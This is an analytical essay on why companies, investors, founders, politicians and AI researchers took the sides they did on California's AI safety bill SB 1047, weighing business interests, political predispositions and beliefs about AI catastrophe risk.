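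Meta's reasons matched its business interests more closely. It had built its AI strategy around Llama, which had been downloaded more than 300 million times, according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*. In June 2024, Meta's Rob Sherman complained to Wiener of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also said, as Andreessen Horowitz later did, that no benchmarks existed for the bill's proposed safety testing.

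Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", LAist reported. A legislative analysis in mid-2024 listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, Meta as having concerns, and IBM as opposed outright, according to Transformer. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter. Google and Microsoft had a further reason for concern because the bill would have required cloud providers like them to check the identities of large customers.

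### How trade associations represented them

Large companies could let trade associations lead the opposition to SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's spring 2024 analysis listed nine trade associations among the bill's opponents but no AI developer. Transformer later found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill or belonged to groups that did. Members don't always agree with their association, as Anthropic's case shows, but trade groups rarely campaign for long against the wishes of most of their largest members.

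The associations featured startups prominently in their arguments. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), issued with other business groups, warned that the bill's effects would "flow downstream" to startups unable to build on the latest models, and to small businesses and researchers. It also warned that identity checks could drive customers away from American cloud providers. That harm would have fallen first on companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

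In its alert, the Chamber compared developers to engine makers who would be "automatically liable" for a dangerous car that someone else had built. This misdescribed the amended bill, which imposed no automatic liability. The Chamber also objected, as Newsom later did, that the thresholds could miss a cheap but dangerous model, though it did not want California to pass a broader law.

Other groups wrote to Newsom in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the bill's requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, published a joint letter whose signers acknowledged that the amendments were made in good faith but repeated the objection that the bill regulated models instead of misuse. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists Engine, which lobbies for startups, and the Silicon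 Valley Leadership Group among the signers. Startups and large companies therefore campaigned together, despite their differences in the market.

### Could the bill have helped large companies anyway?

These positions refute the claim that the largest developers as a group were behind SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz undercut the claim in its own letter by saying that the bill had drawn objections from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem", though it argued a few pages later that the perjury certificate would work "to the benefit of big tech". Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, also claimed that it would give the largest companies an unfair advantage, although several of those companies were paying members of the group.

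A rule can help large companies even if they don't want it. Andreessen Horowitz argued that big software companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups must hire expensive outside counsel. Fixed costs do take up a larger share of a smaller company's budget. If compliance cost $5 million, it would add 5 percent to the computing bill of a developer that spent $100 million on computing for its only covered model, but only 0.5 percent if the developer spent $1 billion. The smaller developer would be at a disadvantage, but it would still be a company that could spend $100 million on a single training run.

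To support its point about lawyers, Andreessen Horowitz cited an article on why OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year. OpenAI was spending most of its money on computing, but it was a poor example of a startup that could not afford legal advice.

A more plausible version of the capture theory involves open models. If the bill had discouraged Meta from publishing its best models, developers of closed models would have faced less competition from free ones. On this theory, Meta should have opposed the bill and OpenAI and Google should have supported it, but all three resisted it. OpenAI and Google may have expected their own liability to cost them more than they would gain from weaker competition from Meta.

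Some provisions in earlier drafts of the bill also aimed to limit the power of large companies. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June draft would have required developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and would have banned anticompetitive terms. Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and could favour some customers over others. Companies hoping to capture their regulator would probably not have asked for the pricing provision, and Anthropic asked legislators to change it.

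### What supporters stood to gain

Anthropic is the best remaining candidate for the capture theory. Its existing safety policy gave it a head start, and it had a reputation among customers for caution. A law against cutting corners would have made that caution less of a competitive disadvantage. But the law would also have made Anthropic less distinctive by requiring its competitors to adopt and publish their own protocols.

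Like Anthropic, OpenAI was a San Francisco company that sold closed models and expected to train covered ones. It also had experience testing models before release; Altman had told Congress that it spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before making it public. Compliance costs were probably similar for the two companies, yet they reached different conclusions. Anthropic's reputation may explain some of the difference, but commercial interest alone seems unlikely to explain all of it.

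Business interests explain Musk's position even less well. He backed SB 1047 while running xAI. He was suing OpenAI at the time and might have been glad to see it regulated, but the bill would have put the same duties on xAI, which was trying to catch up with more established developers. Astral Codex Ten attributed his support to a long interest in AI safety and to the influence of Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI.

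Among the bill's supporters, Hendrycks faced the most specific accusation of self-interest. He ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored the bill, and had co-founded Gray Swan, which makes AI security tools. On 19 July 2024, three days after the company's public launch, the technology publication Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Gray Swan's products seemed well placed to supply the data that the bill's audits would need. If so, Hendrycks was promoting a law that could bring his company customers.

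Gray Swan (2024) answered on 25 July that it took no position on SB 1047, was not an auditing company and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. It said that, to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten valued the stake he gave up at about $20 million. Critics had been right to raise the conflict, because an AI safety law could have increased demand for Gray Swan's tools even if the company never did an audit.

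The history of the audit rule makes it less likely that Hendrycks pushed the bill for profit. The spring draft only recommended outside audits where appropriate. The Future of Life Institute asked for stronger rules, and an Assembly committee made audits mandatory in June. Stronger evidence is that the Center's lobbying arm kept sponsoring the bill until the veto, even though Hendrycks no longer held shares in Gray Swan after July. He also told TIME that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year. In September, a signer of the veto letter still wrote that the bill's supporters had "set up their own companies to benefit from it".

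The Center had an institutional interest too. According to Pirate Wires, it had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. An organisation that depends on such grants has reason to keep attention on the danger, as a trade association does on the cost of regulation. But donors earn no return on a grant, and Anthropic would have been subject to the law, so these ties create a weaker financial motive than a venture firm's shares.

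Other supporters could have gained more directly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed ForHumanity, a charity that develops audit criteria for AI systems, as a supporter. Compulsory audits would have increased demand for its expertise. Research groups that test models might have benefited in the same way. These interests were small compared with those of investors and developers, and most of these groups existed because their founders already thought AI was dangerous.

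### Why startups with no duties took sides

SB 1047 placed no duties on companies that only built applications, so direct costs cannot explain why many founders of those companies opposed it or why Notion supported it.

Notion had an indirect reason to support the bill, since safety duties on model developers could have spared application companies from doing that work themselves. Imbue's support is harder to explain, because it might have had to comply. But the financial risk was fairly small. By the time Imbue could afford to train a covered model, it could also have afforded to comply. Supporting a safety law can also help a company attract researchers who care about safety, but Imbue did not give that as a reason.

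Some founders opposed SB 1047 because they feared losing access to open models. Nick Schifano, chief executive of FastCatalog.ai, wrote on the veto letter's website that his company relied on open-source AI for reasoning tasks. The founders of Tulip Trials and Puma.tech said much the same. Their concern was reasonable, because losing a free model could have raised their costs.

However, this fear cannot explain the whole campaign. Only 16 of the 76 substantive comments on the website mentioned harm to open source. Some of the organisations most dependent on open models were more measured than the founders. On 8 August, a week before the main amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported the goal of responsible development and thought the bill had "significant room to be improved". If reliance on open models had determined how strongly people objected,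 these three should have been among the strongest opponents.

Several founders also asked for rules that could have burdened them more. Schifano preferred regulations "targeting specific deployment circumstances", and ten comments called for the state to regulate harmful uses instead of models. Application companies put AI to use, so many such rules would have applied to them. Notion recognised this danger and drew the opposite conclusion. The founders may have been thinking only of criminals, or they may have expected industry-specific rules to be easier to follow than a general duty on developers. Either way, they were not simply choosing the law with the fewest duties for themselves.

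Founders' reliance on investors may partly explain which side they took. Few founders have time to study a long bill, and an investor's warning is a natural substitute. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it worked closely with founders "to help them navigate hurdles". Founders who expect to raise more money also have a reason to avoid disagreeing publicly with potential investors, although there would be little public evidence of such pressure.

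The evidence that founders borrowed information from their investors is stronger than the evidence that financial pressure swayed them. Y Combinator gathered its founders' signatures in less than 48 hours for a letter that made a false claim about jail. The veto letter reused a sentence from Andreessen Horowitz. Still, many founders may have agreed with their investors beforehand. Separating the two explanations would require comparing founders who relied equally on open models but had different investors.

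A founder's view of their own interests also depended on what they thought the bill said. Anyone who believed Y Combinator's claim about jail had good reason to object, even if SB 1047 would never have covered their company.

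## Did political predispositions predict the sides?

Many technology founders, including many who voted for Democrats, disliked government regulation years before SB 1047, so widespread opposition to the bill was likely. But political party poorly predicted who took which side, and a dislike of regulation that most founders shared cannot explain why some of them supported the bill.

### What founders thought of regulation

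In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed founders and chief executives of technology companies for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), which the *American Journal of Political Science* published in 2019. They chose names at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and contacted 4,245 people, of whom 691 replied. They excluded 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. For comparison, they also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

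Most of the founders were Democrats with liberal views on taxes and social questions. In 2016, 75 percent supported Hillary Clinton and 9 percent Donald Trump. Eighty-three percent favoured higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, 82 percent wanted universal healthcare even if it raised taxes, and 96 percent supported same-sex marriage. Their views on regulation were closer to those of Republican donors. Seventy percent opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company, and 82 percent thought it was too hard to fire workers. Seventy-four percent of founders thought unions should have less influence, compared with only 18 percent of Democratic donors.

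The researchers also asked people to choose among four statements about whether government should tightly regulate business and whether it should tax the wealthy to pay for social programmes.

| Group | Regulate and redistribute | Redistribute only | Regulate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
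| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

Fewer than a quarter of founders said they would like to live in a society where government provided only defence and policing, so "libertarian" does not describe most of them.

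These results predict that most founders would oppose SB 1047, whichever party they voted for. They also predict that a minority would support it, because about 21 percent of founders chose one of the two statements that called for tight regulation.

### Was it only self-interest?

Founders might dislike regulation simply because it costs them money. Broockman and colleagues argued that many also had a lasting sympathy for markets and entrepreneurs, which had helped draw them into the industry. To separate the two explanations, they asked about businesses in which founders had nothing at stake.

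In one experiment, researchers asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93 percent of those asked about Uber and 96 percent of those asked about florists said the practice was fair. Most Democrats and Republicans in the public thought the florists were unfair. The founders seem to have been defending a principle, not their own industry. But the principle concerned prices, and someone who holds it can still support safety tests for dangerous products.

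A second experiment gave the argument weaker support. The researchers asked how far people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 4, that government regulation did more harm than good, and varied the industry in the question. Their regression results imply these averages:

| Group | Business in general | Technology | Finance | Pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 2.61 | 2.89 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
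| Democratic donors | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Democrats in the public | 2.58 | 2.77 | 2.38 | 2.48 |

Founders were 0.78 points more hostile to regulating technology than to regulating finance. Democratic donors showed the same gap, which suggests that founders were not just protecting their own industry, but the gap was half as large among ordinary Democrats. Founders were less hostile than ordinary Democrats to regulating banks and drug companies, and slightly more hostile to regulating technology. That pattern fits self-interest at least as well as a general dislike of regulation, though some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

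A third test covered six industries. On a scale from 0 to 1, founders were 0.083 points more opposed than Democratic donors and citizens to regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. The difference was about the same for drones, self-driving cars and internet data. This supports the paper's claim that founders' opposition to regulation extended beyond technology, but the effect was modest.

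Finally, they surveyed Stanford students, most of whom had no company to protect. PsyPost's *Tech entrepreneurs don't fit the profile of libertarians* (2018) reports samples of 158 computer science majors and 150 biology majors. Fifty-seven percent of the computer science majors and 39 percent of the biology majors favored redistribution without tight regulation. As the researchers acknowledged, the computer science majors may have been thinking of their future careers, but that would not explain why they also wanted to tax the wealthy.

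In later research on small business owners, Malhotra found that the experience of running a business leads people to adopt conservative views on regulation. For example, doctors who own their practices are 2.5 to 5 percentage points more likely to register as Republicans than doctors who don't, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Closer Look at Small Business Owners Reveals Their Political Preferences*. If founders learn to dislike regulation by having to comply with it, their attitude comes partly from their business interests, and no survey can fully separate the attitude from the interests.

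The Foundation for American Innovation's *Entrepreneur Survey on Regulatory Threats to Emerging Technologies* reported that founders approved of regulation that let informed users consent to risky technologies. That principle is hard to apply to SB 1047, because the victims of an epidemic or an attack on the power grid would mostly not be users of the model involved. Broockman and colleagues did not ask about catastrophic risk either. The founders they surveyed were less opposed to bank regulation, which suggests that a founder's reaction to an AI law might depend on whether they compared AI to Uber, where a failure mainly hurts customers, or to a bank, where a failure can damage the whole economy.

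### Democrats on both sides

LegiScan's *Votes* lists four legislators behind SB 1047, all Democrats. Many of the bill's prominent critics were Democrats too, as the survey of founders would suggest. Vivian Shen, who runs the startups Acely AI and Juni Learning, told Newsom that "as a lifelong Democrat" she hoped the party would "stay pro-business". Hers was the only one of the 76 substantive comments on the veto letter's website to mention the writer's party.

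In the other comments, opponents expressed differing views on regulation. Scott Brennan, a publisher, wanted less of it "in California in general". But Tiffany Long of Kindo wrote that she generally favoured well-thought-out rules, and Rob Leclerc of the investment firm AgFunder expected that there would be "a time and a place for safety regulations". Some of this openness to regulation may have been politeness towards a governor who supported regulating AI. General hostility to regulation better explains why the think-tank staff signed. At least nine of the 14 signers from advocacy groups and think tanks worked for organisations that usually favour lighter regulation, such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Abundance Institute.

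After some of the industry's biggest names endorsed Trump in the 2024 presidential election, hundreds of other venture capitalists backed Kamala Harris, according to ABC News' *Which candidate is better for tech innovation?* Snyder's *The VCs for Kamala Survey* (2024) covered investors who had pledged to support Harris. The Star's *Silicon Valley backers want Harris to prioritize abortion rights, pro-tech policies* (2024) put the number of respondents at 225. Like the founders surveyed in 2017, they were liberal on taxes, and 81 percent wanted higher taxes on large estates. They also accepted at least one regulation of employers, since 83.5 percent thought non-compete agreements should be unenforceable nationwide, a rule that also helps startups hire from larger companies. Almost all of them, 97 percent, said officials could not regulate technologies such as AI effectively without knowing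 more about them.

Snyder reported nothing about SB 1047, and the respondents chose to sign the pledge and to answer, so they do not represent investors in general. Still, people who doubt officials' competence, as these respondents did, could oppose a bill without objecting to regulation in principle. William Tatum, who runs the startup Atlas 3DSS, expressed this doubt when he told Newsom that local officials did not understand the technology.

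Presidential choices did not predict positions on SB 1047. Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz all supported Trump, as Khaleej Times (2024) reported, but Musk backed the bill while Andreessen and Horowitz's firm fought it. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman signed the pledge supporting Harris and opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten reported that a statewide poll found strong support for the bill among both Democrats and Republicans.

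Horowitz doesn't fit the profile of the founders surveyed in 2017 either. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Tech for Trump*, he cited a Democratic proposal to tax unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets not yet sold. Most founders in the survey wanted higher taxes on the wealthy, although their own shares would also have been exposed to such a tax. Investors may differ from founders on such questions, and the survey did not sample them separately.

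### Why Democrats in Congress opposed it

Eight of California's House Democrats wrote to Newsom on 15 August opposing SB 1047, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, criticised it separately. On KQED radio she called it "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed". After the veto she thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Politico had reported a possible electoral motive, since Wiener might run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi denied that the election was a factor.

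Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, shared her concern for small companies. He feared that the bill would be "punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses", according to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. Like the founders, he sympathized with entrepreneurs, but he lacked their general dislike of regulation. He agreed that AI needed legislation, and wanted it to protect workers and address misinformation and inequality.

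Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo (2024) made the most detailed Democratic case against the bill, in a letter to the Assembly's speaker after the August amendments. They argued that the tests and standards the bill relied on were underdeveloped. They also thought it would do little to stop weapons, because a developer in another state could publish an open model that Californians could download. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons. The downloading argument holds only if the bill would not have bound developers outside California, which Wiener disputed.

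Neither of them opposed regulation in general. They had defended California's privacy and clean-air rules against federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. They also supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections and welcomed its public reports. They objected to this bill's design and to California acting alone. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren repeated that AI risk "should be handled at the federal level", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

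Technology founders could still have influenced Democrats who did not share their views. Most Democratic donors surveyed in 2017 expected founders to gain influence in the party. In the Crooked Timber essay *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Malhotra asked whether founders would try to change the party from within or leave it. By 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed Trump, while other opponents of SB 1047 were appealing to Democratic politicians. The investor Ron Conway, a close ally of Newsom, had given $200,000 to the campaign against recalling him in 2021. Astral Codex Ten reported that Conway lobbied against SB 1047, but its account comes from the bill's supporters and does not prove that his lobbying decided the veto.

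### Technology optimists and accelerationists

Some opponents had a more specific predisposition than a dislike of regulation. They believed that faster technological progress was good in itself or for almost everyone. Andreessen set out this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023, arguing that technology and free markets were the main sources of rising living standards and that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. He thought society was held back by ideas such as talk of existential risk and the precautionary principle, which favours restricting a technology until its makers show it is safe. Like the founders in their 2017 answers, he saw no conflict between free markets and a welfare state, because he thought markets create the wealth that pays for one.

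Guillaume Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic, helped start the effective accelerationism movement, at first under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He argued that civilisation should keep growing by using more energy and building more intelligence. He thought control of AI by a few institutions was more dangerous than rapid progress in AI.

Accelerationists had a reason to oppose SB 1047 even if it cost startups nothing, because they would count any delay to frontier models as a loss. Yet the *Open Letter* to Newsom, which Verdon signed, argued that "regulatory ambiguity" would paralyse small startups. Verdon may have believed this too, or he may have chosen an argument that a Democratic governor was more likely to accept. Lobbying letters are therefore a poor guide to what their signers believe.

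Optimism about technology was also common among the bill's supporters. *A Right to Warn*, written by lab employees, said AI could bring "unprecedented benefits to humanity", a passage the Assembly privacy committee quoted. Musk had built rockets and electric cars and often attacked government regulation. The founders of Notion and Imbue were building AI products, and CalMatters found another startup founder, Ari Kagan, who backed the bill. Dean Ball, who opposed it, described the AI safety movement as broadly "pro-science, techno-optimist, anti-stagnation", and sceptical of large state intervention in the economy.

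Wiener was known for loosening regulation of home-building. In his reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he called AI "incredibly exciting" and said innovation and public safety were complementary. A technology optimist could support SB 1047, as Notion's Simon Last did, on the grounds that an AI disaster would set the technology back. Optimists who thought such a disaster very unlikely would expect the bill only to delay AI development.

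### Effective altruism as a social tie

Opponents often attributed support for SB 1047 to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others. Many effective altruists consider preventing an AI catastrophe one of those ways. When someone posted a list of groups that supported the bill and had ties to the movement, Garry Tan of Y Combinator replied, "EA just doing EA things", Goldman reported.

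The bill did have ties to the movement. Open Philanthropy, which had funded the Center for AI Safety, was closely associated with it. Social contacts also helped bring the idea to Wiener. He had attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the movement, reported that its writer's former girlfriend had explained AI risk to Wiener months before he proposed the bill.

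But the movement was only part of the coalition. Economic Security California, another sponsor, was a progressive group whose main contribution was CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill largely because it feared that AI would copy its members' voices and take their jobs. According to Ball, some of its members dismissed the possibility of an AI catastrophe.

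Tan's remark was a fair prediction of who would support the bill, but not an argument against its contents. People join effective altruist groups because they already worry about AI, so membership may reflect their beliefs more than it creates them. Founders who join Y Combinator may likewise already hold the views common there. Both networks could spread arguments and collect signatures quickly, and both had chosen or attracted people likely to agree.

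### What the data cannot connect

Measuring the influence of predispositions would require knowing each founder's general attitude to regulation before 2024 and their position on SB 1047. Broockman and colleagues recorded attitudes seven years before the bill existed. The veto letter shows positions on the bill but not earlier attitudes to regulation. Snyder published investors' political views without their opinions of the bill. The statewide poll covered technology workers, most of whom are not founders.

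It is therefore impossible to say how many opponents would have changed their minds if they had viewed regulation differently. Inferring their view of regulation from their position on the bill would be circular. Many venture capitalists kept opposing the bill after the August amendments, as Dan Hendrycks had predicted. But the amended bill still placed duties on model developers, which had been their main objection from the start, so their continued opposition doesn't show that they would have opposed any bill. Ball's position depended on what a bill contained. After the veto, he suggested considering audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements as separate measures.

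About four in five founders shared this dislike, but only a small fraction of California's AI startups signed either of the opponents' public letters, so it also does little to explain who took part. The signatures were not independent of one another either. *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams*, a study of 1,125 American startups that a journal accepted in November 2025, found that founders tend to team up with people who share their politics, so seven signatures from one company may represent one shared outlook.

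Researchers could learn more by matching the signers to voter files and campaign donations, which Malhotra used in the study of small business owners. Those records would show each signer's party but not their view of regulation, and predictions based on party alone would have been wrong about Musk, Hoffman and Pelosi.

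## Did beliefs about AI risk predict the sides?

Many of SB 1047's supporters in the industry worried about an AI catastrophe, and far fewer of its best-known critics did, but not everyone who worried supported the bill. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed a public warning about extinction in 2023, and a year later their companies disagreed about the bill, mainly over who should act on the danger.

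### Four separate beliefs

To expect much good from SB 1047, a person had to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, that this might happen fairly soon, that the largest models would add to the danger, and that a California law would reduce it. Someone who doubted any one of these had reason to think the bill was pointless.

Suppose one founder puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 10 percent and thinks the bill would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. Another puts the chance at 1 percent but thinks the bill would prevent one in ten. Both expect the bill to lower the chance by 0.1 percentage points, although the first thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely. A third founder, who is very worried but thinks the bill would make a catastrophe more likely, should oppose it.

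Some opponents rejected the first belief. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, attributed the regulation of AI research to "the illusion of 'existential risks'", according to The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech*. In comments published with the *Open Letter* asking for a veto, Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress wrote of "theoretical harms", and Einar Vollset of the investment firm TinySeed wrote of "unfalsifiable beliefs". Vollset's complaint is fair about a prediction of extinction with no date, but less fair about the bill's narrower concerns, because researchers can test whether a model helps a novice plan a biological attack.

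In August 2024, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell wrote with Lawrence Lessig that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to require testing and common-sense precautions, TIME reported. They also worried about AI agents acting without human oversight.

People who agreed that the danger was real disagreed about how soon it would come. Anthropic thought serious misuse might be possible in one to three years, and the lab employees who backed the bill expected severe risks "soon". Notion (2024) accepted that existing models lacked the hazardous capabilities, but saw "warning signs" in the strongest ones and wanted developers to test the next generation. According to VentureBeat, LeCun thought such people had a "distorted view" of what AI could do in the near term.

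Other opponents called the law premature but did not say the danger was distant. Eric Auld of the AI company Together AI wrote that nobody yet knew the right safety standards, which probably differed between applications. Anthropic partly agreed. It thought detailed rules might make sense in two to three years, once companies knew which precautions worked. By its own estimates, serious misuse could happen before anyone knew how best to prevent it, so it wanted developers to choose their own precautions.

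The third belief was about model size. Notion thought the largest models deserved the closest attention, while Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, asked whether regulators should evaluate a system's actual risks, regardless of what it cost to build. Someone who shared Newsom's concern about small, specialised models could take AI risk seriously and still think the bill covered the wrong models.

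Most of the prominent critics concentrated on the fourth belief. Andreessen Horowitz called Wiener's security goal "laudable" but expected almost no benefit from his bill. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) also endorsed safe development before objecting to the bill's consequences. Such phrases are a normal courtesy in letters to legislators and don't show how dangerous the critics thought AI was.

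Two academics thought the bill could make AI less safe. Ion Stoica of Berkeley predicted "a more dangerous, less safe world", according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. His colleague Joseph Gonzalez told Newsom that researchers needed open-source models to study AI safety, and that the bill would end their development. Anyone who believed this would have had more reason to oppose the bill the more they worried about AI. But the argument holds only if the bill would have stopped developers from publishing models, which was far from certain.

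Zachary Kallenborn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies accepted that AI risks were "worth worry" but thought the bill's definition of harm was too broad. It covered weapons attacks that caused mass casualties, and he thought it should have covered only catastrophic ones.

### The signers of the 2023 extinction statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Wiener did not publish his outline until September, so nobody signed in order to help or hurt SB 1047. The table gives the later positions of some prominent signers, or of their companies.

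| Signer | Role in 2023 | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Professors | Supported |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director, Center for AI Safety | Supported; the Center's lobbying arm sponsored the bill |
| Simon Last | Co-founder, Notion | Supported |
| Kanjun Qiu | Chief executive of Generally Intelligent, later renamed Imbue | Imbue supported |
| Chris Olah | Co-founder, Anthropic | Supported |
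| Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders | OpenAI staff | Supported, after leaving OpenAI |
| Vitalik Buterin | Founder, Ethereum | Praised the bill, according to its sponsors |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | OpenAI opposed |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Google opposed unless amended |

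Among these people, those who spoke for themselves supported the bill. The opposition came from companies whose leaders had signed, and a company's position may differ from its leader's. Jason Kwon, not Altman, made OpenAI's case against the bill, and 19 Google DeepMind employees contradicted Google.

The bill's best-known critics, LeCun, Stoica, Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, did not sign the statement, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. No signer's name matches that of any of the 224 people who asked Newsom for a veto. This is limited evidence that beliefs about risk predicted the sides, because most signers were academics or worked at large AI developers, while the veto letter drew mainly on startups. Few people would have appeared on both lists even if beliefs about risk had made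 no difference.

The list also includes investors, such as Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital and Ela Madej of 50Y, which shows that a venture capitalist could publicly take the risk of extinction seriously. Neither Wolfe nor Madej joined the veto letter, but that doesn't show what they thought of the bill.

Some people supported SB 1047 without having signed the statement, including Lessig and Elon Musk, though Musk cited the "risk to the public" when he backed the bill, according to Fortune (2024). Belief in a catastrophe was not strictly necessary either, since the actors' union supported the bill although some of its members dismissed the idea. Among startup founders, though, the belief may have been close to necessary. Last and Qiu, whose companies' support was hard to explain by business interests, had both signed the statement more than a year earlier.

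Belief in AI risk was clearly not enough to predict support for the bill. About 30 people who gave OpenAI as their employer signed the 2023 statement, including its chief scientist and chief technology officer, and the company still opposed the bill. The statement covered only the first of the four beliefs, so signers did not have to think that extinction was near, that regulators should measure computing power, or that California should act before Congress.

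Like Saunders and Kokotajlo, Wiener thought that companies that had promised safety tests should accept a law requiring them. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he complained that "now they all hate that". The complaint was unfair to Anthropic. A company could also sincerely want to run tests without wanting a state attorney general to judge them.

OpenAI and Anthropic differed most clearly over what to do while Congress was inactive. OpenAI wanted federal agencies to handle threats to national security. Anthropic agreed this might be best in theory but doubted Congress would act in time. It suggested that California could draw on guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, which would have given the state some of the expertise OpenAI thought it lacked. Two companies with a similar fear could disagree about the bill because they expected different things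 from Congress.

### Did people's jobs shape their beliefs?

Beliefs about AI risk would explain much less of the split if people adopted them to suit their work. LeCun made a version of this argument against the lab employees, blaming their views on inexperience, "naïveté" about how hard the next steps in AI would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". People who work at a frontier developer could plausibly come to expect faster progress, since their company raises money and recruits staff on that expectation.

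But LeCun was answering Hinton, who was experienced and no longer worked for a developer, having left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks. The argument also applies to LeCun, because Meta's AI strategy depended on publishing powerful models, and calling them dangerous would have been awkward for its chief AI scientist. Hinton and LeCun had shared a Turing Award with Bengio for their work on neural networks, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain their disagreement.

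In other cases the belief came first and led people to the job. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that they had joined OpenAI "because we wanted to ensure the safety" of its systems, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*. Because safety jobs attract people who already hold this belief, it is misleading to treat support among safety researchers as the view of AI staff in general. But Saunders and Kokotajlo's belief is harder to dismiss as convenient, since they later gave up well-paid jobs over it.

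Last's signature is the most useful for separating belief from self-interest, because Notion relied on other companies' models and had little to gain in 2023 from a warning that AI might cause extinction. He also signed before there was a bill to support. Qiu's signature is slightly weaker evidence, because a company that trains its own models may benefit if people think they are powerful.

Job titles alone are a poor guide to beliefs about AI risk. Oleksii Kuchaiev, who directed work on "AI model alignment" at the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the veto letter. Alignment can mean preventing an AI system from escaping human control, but it can also mean training a chatbot to follow instructions, and people who do the latter don't necessarily fear a catastrophe.

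### What polls and comments measured

Wiener said on the podcast that polls had put statewide support for SB 1047 at close to 80 percent, but he gave no sample sizes or question wording. He also said supporters and opponents had conducted some of the polling jointly, but a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on reportedly found 62 percent support. Kevin Frazier, one of the podcast's two hosts, was sceptical of AI polls in general. He compared them to asking people whether quasars will end the world, which sounds frightening even though nobody knows the answer.

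In its press release, the Center for AI Safety cited another poll, in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. That figure measures fear among the general public, while Wiener's figures measure support for a bill. None of them can show whether the founders, investors or lab employees who feared AI most were also the most likely to want regulation. In a useful survey, the same people would answer questions about all four beliefs and then about a specific bill, preferably before they had heard which side their investors or employers were on.

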